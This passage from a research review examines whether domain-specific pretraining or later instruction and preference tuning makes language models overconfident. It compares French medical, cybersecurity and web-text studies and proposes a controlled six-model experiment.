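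The experiments used only questions and answers, on instruction-tuned models with at most 13 billion parameters, so how far this extends to raw text can only be inferred. Continued pretraining uses the same log loss, and general models have probably already trained on much of PubMed. If the result holds for raw text, familiar English medical text should raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy, while less familiar text, such as German medical pages or Brazilian legal ones, should raise both together.

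Raw text would probably have a weaker effect than training questions. A question has one right answer, so training can keep pushing the probability of that answer towards 1. A sentence in a research paper can continue in many ways, and training on it once is unlikely to make the model put most of its probability on a single continuation. A similar effect is more plausible when developers train on a small collection several times, as in the Brazilian study.

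Training on new facts may also do harm that ECE doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new knowledge encouraged models to hallucinate. A model could therefore become better calibrated on exam questions and still make up more answers when it should abstain.

### A French study that varied the starting model

Belmadani and colleagues used twelve starting models, while most studies of domain text use one. The twelve were Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each as a general base model, an instruction-tuned model and a medical model such as BioMistral or Meditron-7B. They tested each one without further training, after three passes over 4 gigabytes of French medical text, after fine-tuning on about 543,000 French medical questions and answers, and after both.

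The table gives the percentage of single-answer questions that the Mistral models got right when they could choose only among the option letters.

| Starting model | Nothing added | Raw text | Questions and answers | Raw text, then questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.9 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| BioMistral | 26.7 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 32.6 |

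The calculation from the invented example can also be applied to accuracy instead of the gap. For Mistral 7B Instruct, raw text raised accuracy by 3.9 points without the question training and lowered it by 1.5 points with the question training, an interaction of −5.4 points. For BioMistral, raw text lowered accuracy by 1.0 point without the question training and raised it by 1.0 point with the question training. A study with a single starting model could have found that medical text helps or that it hurts, depending on the model and on whether it was tested before or after the question training.

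Training on raw text alone produced no statistically significant improvement in eight of the twelve starting models. Question training helped more reliably, and where combining the two scored highest, it rarely beat question training alone by more than 1.3 points. No model got more than a third of the single-answer questions right.

There is less evidence on confidence. Belmadani and colleagues analysed answer probabilities only for the Mistral models and did not report ECE. Their "confidence gap", which grew with added training, is the difference between the probabilities of the correct options and those of the other options, and is unrelated to the overconfidence gap. On 20.3% of questions with several correct options, the Mistral 7B base model ranked the correct options highest but still gave the wrong set. This rose to 25.6% after training on raw text and questions. The rise is consistent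 with growing overconfidence but doesn't establish it, because the share of exactly right answers also rose, from 0.4% to 6.1%.

Translation may also affect calibration. Every model was more accurate on an English exam translated into French than on one originally written in French, and most were more confident in their wrong answers on the translated exam. The two exams contain different questions, so translation may not be the cause. Still, BioMistral's calibration figures come from machine-translated questions, so they may not hold for questions originally written in the target languages.

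The study offers some indirect evidence about wording. About 83% of the fine-tuning examples had a single letter as the answer. After this fine-tuning, Mistral 7B Instruct's average reply to an open-ended question shrank from 134 words to 20, and the two Llama 2 chat models' replies shrank from more than 220 words to fewer than 20, which leaves little room for caveats. The paper's table shows that training on raw text also shortened replies in nine of the twelve models, which contradicts the statement in its text that they became longer.

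For each starting model, the design isolates the effects of training on French medical text and of practice on French medical questions. There is no control trained on general French text, so the effect of the medical content can't be separated from the effect of additional French. The fine-tuning was exam practice rather than the broad tuning that produces an assistant, and there was no preference tuning.

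### Varying only the later training

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, instead varied only the later training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for cybersecurity with 100 worked solutions, 3,000 questions without answers, or both. One existing method trains the model to imitate the worked solutions. Another rewards the model for being certain, whether or not it is right. Their method, HyTuning, combines the two and gives the certainty reward more weight when each step of the reasoning makes the model surer of its final answer.

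The aim was for a model's most confident answers to be right, and low confidence did not have to match low accuracy. The table shows a score for errors among the most confident 5%, 10% and 20% of answers to 500 cybersecurity questions, where lower is better.

| Training | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| Worked solutions | 23.8 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Certainty reward | 28.3 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
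| HyTuning | 6.8 | 11.8 | 17.2 |

With the certainty reward, errors were slightly more common among the answers the model was surest of. With HyTuning, errors were much less common among the surest answers, although 4 of the 25 most confident were still wrong. The certainty reward also raised certainty steeply during training. On the small data set, it left the model with the highest certainty and the lowest accuracy of the versions whose progress was plotted.

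Since every version started from the same model, the differences must come from the later training. This supports the claim that confident errors depend on what tuning rewards. But the score depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence. A model with 99% confidence in its best answers and 98% in its worst would score the same as one with 90% and 20%, so the results don't show how large the overconfidence gap was. Even before this training, the starting model's most confident answers were wrong more often than its answers overall.

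Ma and colleagues also suggest that professional text has a definitive tone, and that tuning on it may encourage answers more confident than the model's knowledge justifies. This applies the register explanation to tuning data. They do not test it, because they have no version of the model trained on raw professional text or on hedged examples.

### The case for the pretraining explanation

Small models trained on different web text provide the best evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on confidence. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) uses a score that is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and negative when it is less confident in them. At 240 million parameters, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational value, was 5 points more accurate on a language inference task than one trained on RefinedWeb,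 a general web collection. But the FineWeb-Edu model scored −0.12, compared with 0.68 for the RefinedWeb model. The educational text made the model more accurate but its confidence misleading, roughly as the register version would predict for textbook-like prose.

Instruction tuning did not remove these patterns. The score stayed near 0.8 on science tasks and poor on common-sense tasks. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning cannot easily overwrite the effects of the pretraining mixture.

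The best reply is that this score measures how a model's confidence ranks its answers and ignores how high that confidence is. A model that was right half the time, but 30% sure of its wrong answers and 20% sure of its right ones, would have a negative score even though it was underconfident. The models are also about a thirtieth of the size of Meditron-7B, and the work covers instruction tuning but not preference tuning, which is the main cause of overconfidence according to the tuning explanation.

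Training on professional text doesn't always make a model's confidence misleading, either. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) tested small GPT-2 models trained only on neuroscience literature, which had to choose between two versions of an abstract. The difference in perplexity between the versions served as the measure of confidence. The models were right more often when they were more confident, as human experts were, even without assistant tuning. Like the web-text result, this shows only that confidence rose with accuracy, not that the two matched in level.

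### The case for the tuning explanation

The tuning explanation has better-matched evidence, because a base model and its tuned version share all their pretraining text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six such pairs with the same plain prompt, and ECE was higher for the tuned model in every pair. ECE over all four options can't reveal excess confidence, but the researchers also had the models rate each option separately, which avoids that problem. They measured confidence by stated percentages, the probability of "true", and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". With the plain prompt, the tuned model was worse calibrated in all six pairs by all three measures.

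One matched comparison also suggests that medical training can leave overconfidence unchanged. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Qwen 2.5 3B and a medical version, MedQwen 2.5 3B, both answered 40% of the MedQA questions correctly with a confidence of 0.90, an overconfidence gap of 50 points. The tuning explanation predicts equal gaps. But this is a single pair with rounded figures, and the paper describes its medical models as fine-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of raw text.

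Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reason step by step were poorly calibrated because they were systematically underconfident. These models therefore don't show that overconfidence can arise without tuning.

Tuning can improve calibration on some tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured how well models sort users' requests into categories. In eight pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) in five and lowered it in three. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also became better calibrated, although tuning made the same model worse on MMLU.

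The base Llama model's ECE was 0.396 on the sorting task, against 0.066 on MMLU, so it probably struggled with the format. Tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, which can raise accuracy enough to shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if confidence also rises. The researchers also describe their measure of confidence as approximate. The sorting result therefore doesn't overturn the MMLU result, but it shows that tuning has no fixed effect on calibration, so a study of domain models should not assume one.

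### The experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would make three versions of one general base model. The first would get extra pretraining on domain text, the second would get the same amount of extra pretraining on general text in the same language, and the third would get no extra pretraining. Each version would then be copied, and the three copies would get the same instruction and preference tuning. The six models would allow four comparisons.

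| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Domain text against general text | The effect of the subject and style of the text |
| General text against no added text | The effect of further training on any text |
| Tuned copy against untuned copy | The effect of tuning |
| The domain-text effect after tuning against the same effect before tuning | The interaction |

The developers would need to use the same tuning examples, order and number of steps for every version, and repeat the training with different random seeds, since two runs with identical settings can give slightly different models. Testing between the tuning stages would also help. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with one line of models based on Mistral 7B, comparing the base model with its instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions.

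A study would measure answer probabilities on exam questions written after the training data ends, and report accuracy and mean confidence separately. To test abstention, it would need to mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so that a model can't do well by always declining. To test wording, it would need to ask open-ended questions and count hedges and assured phrases separately for right and wrong answers, because a firm tone is a fault only when the answer is wrong.

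The last two measurements are hard to make on untuned models, which may not answer a question at all. Putting the same worked examples in every prompt, including some that end in "I don't know", would help. The untuned copies' results would still depend on those examples, so the comparison between domain and general text would be most reliable among the tuned copies.

If the domain and general versions were equally confident at equal accuracy, and all three versions became much more overconfident after tuning, that would be strong evidence for the tuning explanation in that field. A difference between the domain and general versions that remained after tuning would support the pretraining explanation, and its direction would show whether it favoured the scarcity version or the register version. Testing the register version properly would require two more models, one trained on flatly worded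 text such as guidelines and one on hedged text such as clinical notes. An effect of domain text that appeared only after tuning would fit neither explanation in its simple form.

A brief search found no study that has run this experiment, though one may exist. Several have run parts of it, but the German study of medical text started from tuned models, the larger SaulLM work reported only task scores, and the French study had no general-text control.

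Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for small models. Belmadani and colleagues estimate about $1,200 for continued pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and about $360 for fine-tuning it. At those prices, two pretraining runs and three fine-tuning runs would cost about $3,500, excluding preference tuning and repeat runs.

The Brazilian models could reduce the new training needed, because they already include general and specialised versions of the same Qwen2.5 base models. Only the specialised versions were trained on the same text more than once, so comparing them with the general versions would mix the effect of subject with the effect of repetition. Using checkpoints from the first 8.4 billion tokens of training, before any text repeats, would avoid this. Those checkpoints and the original Qwen2.5 models would then need identical tuning.
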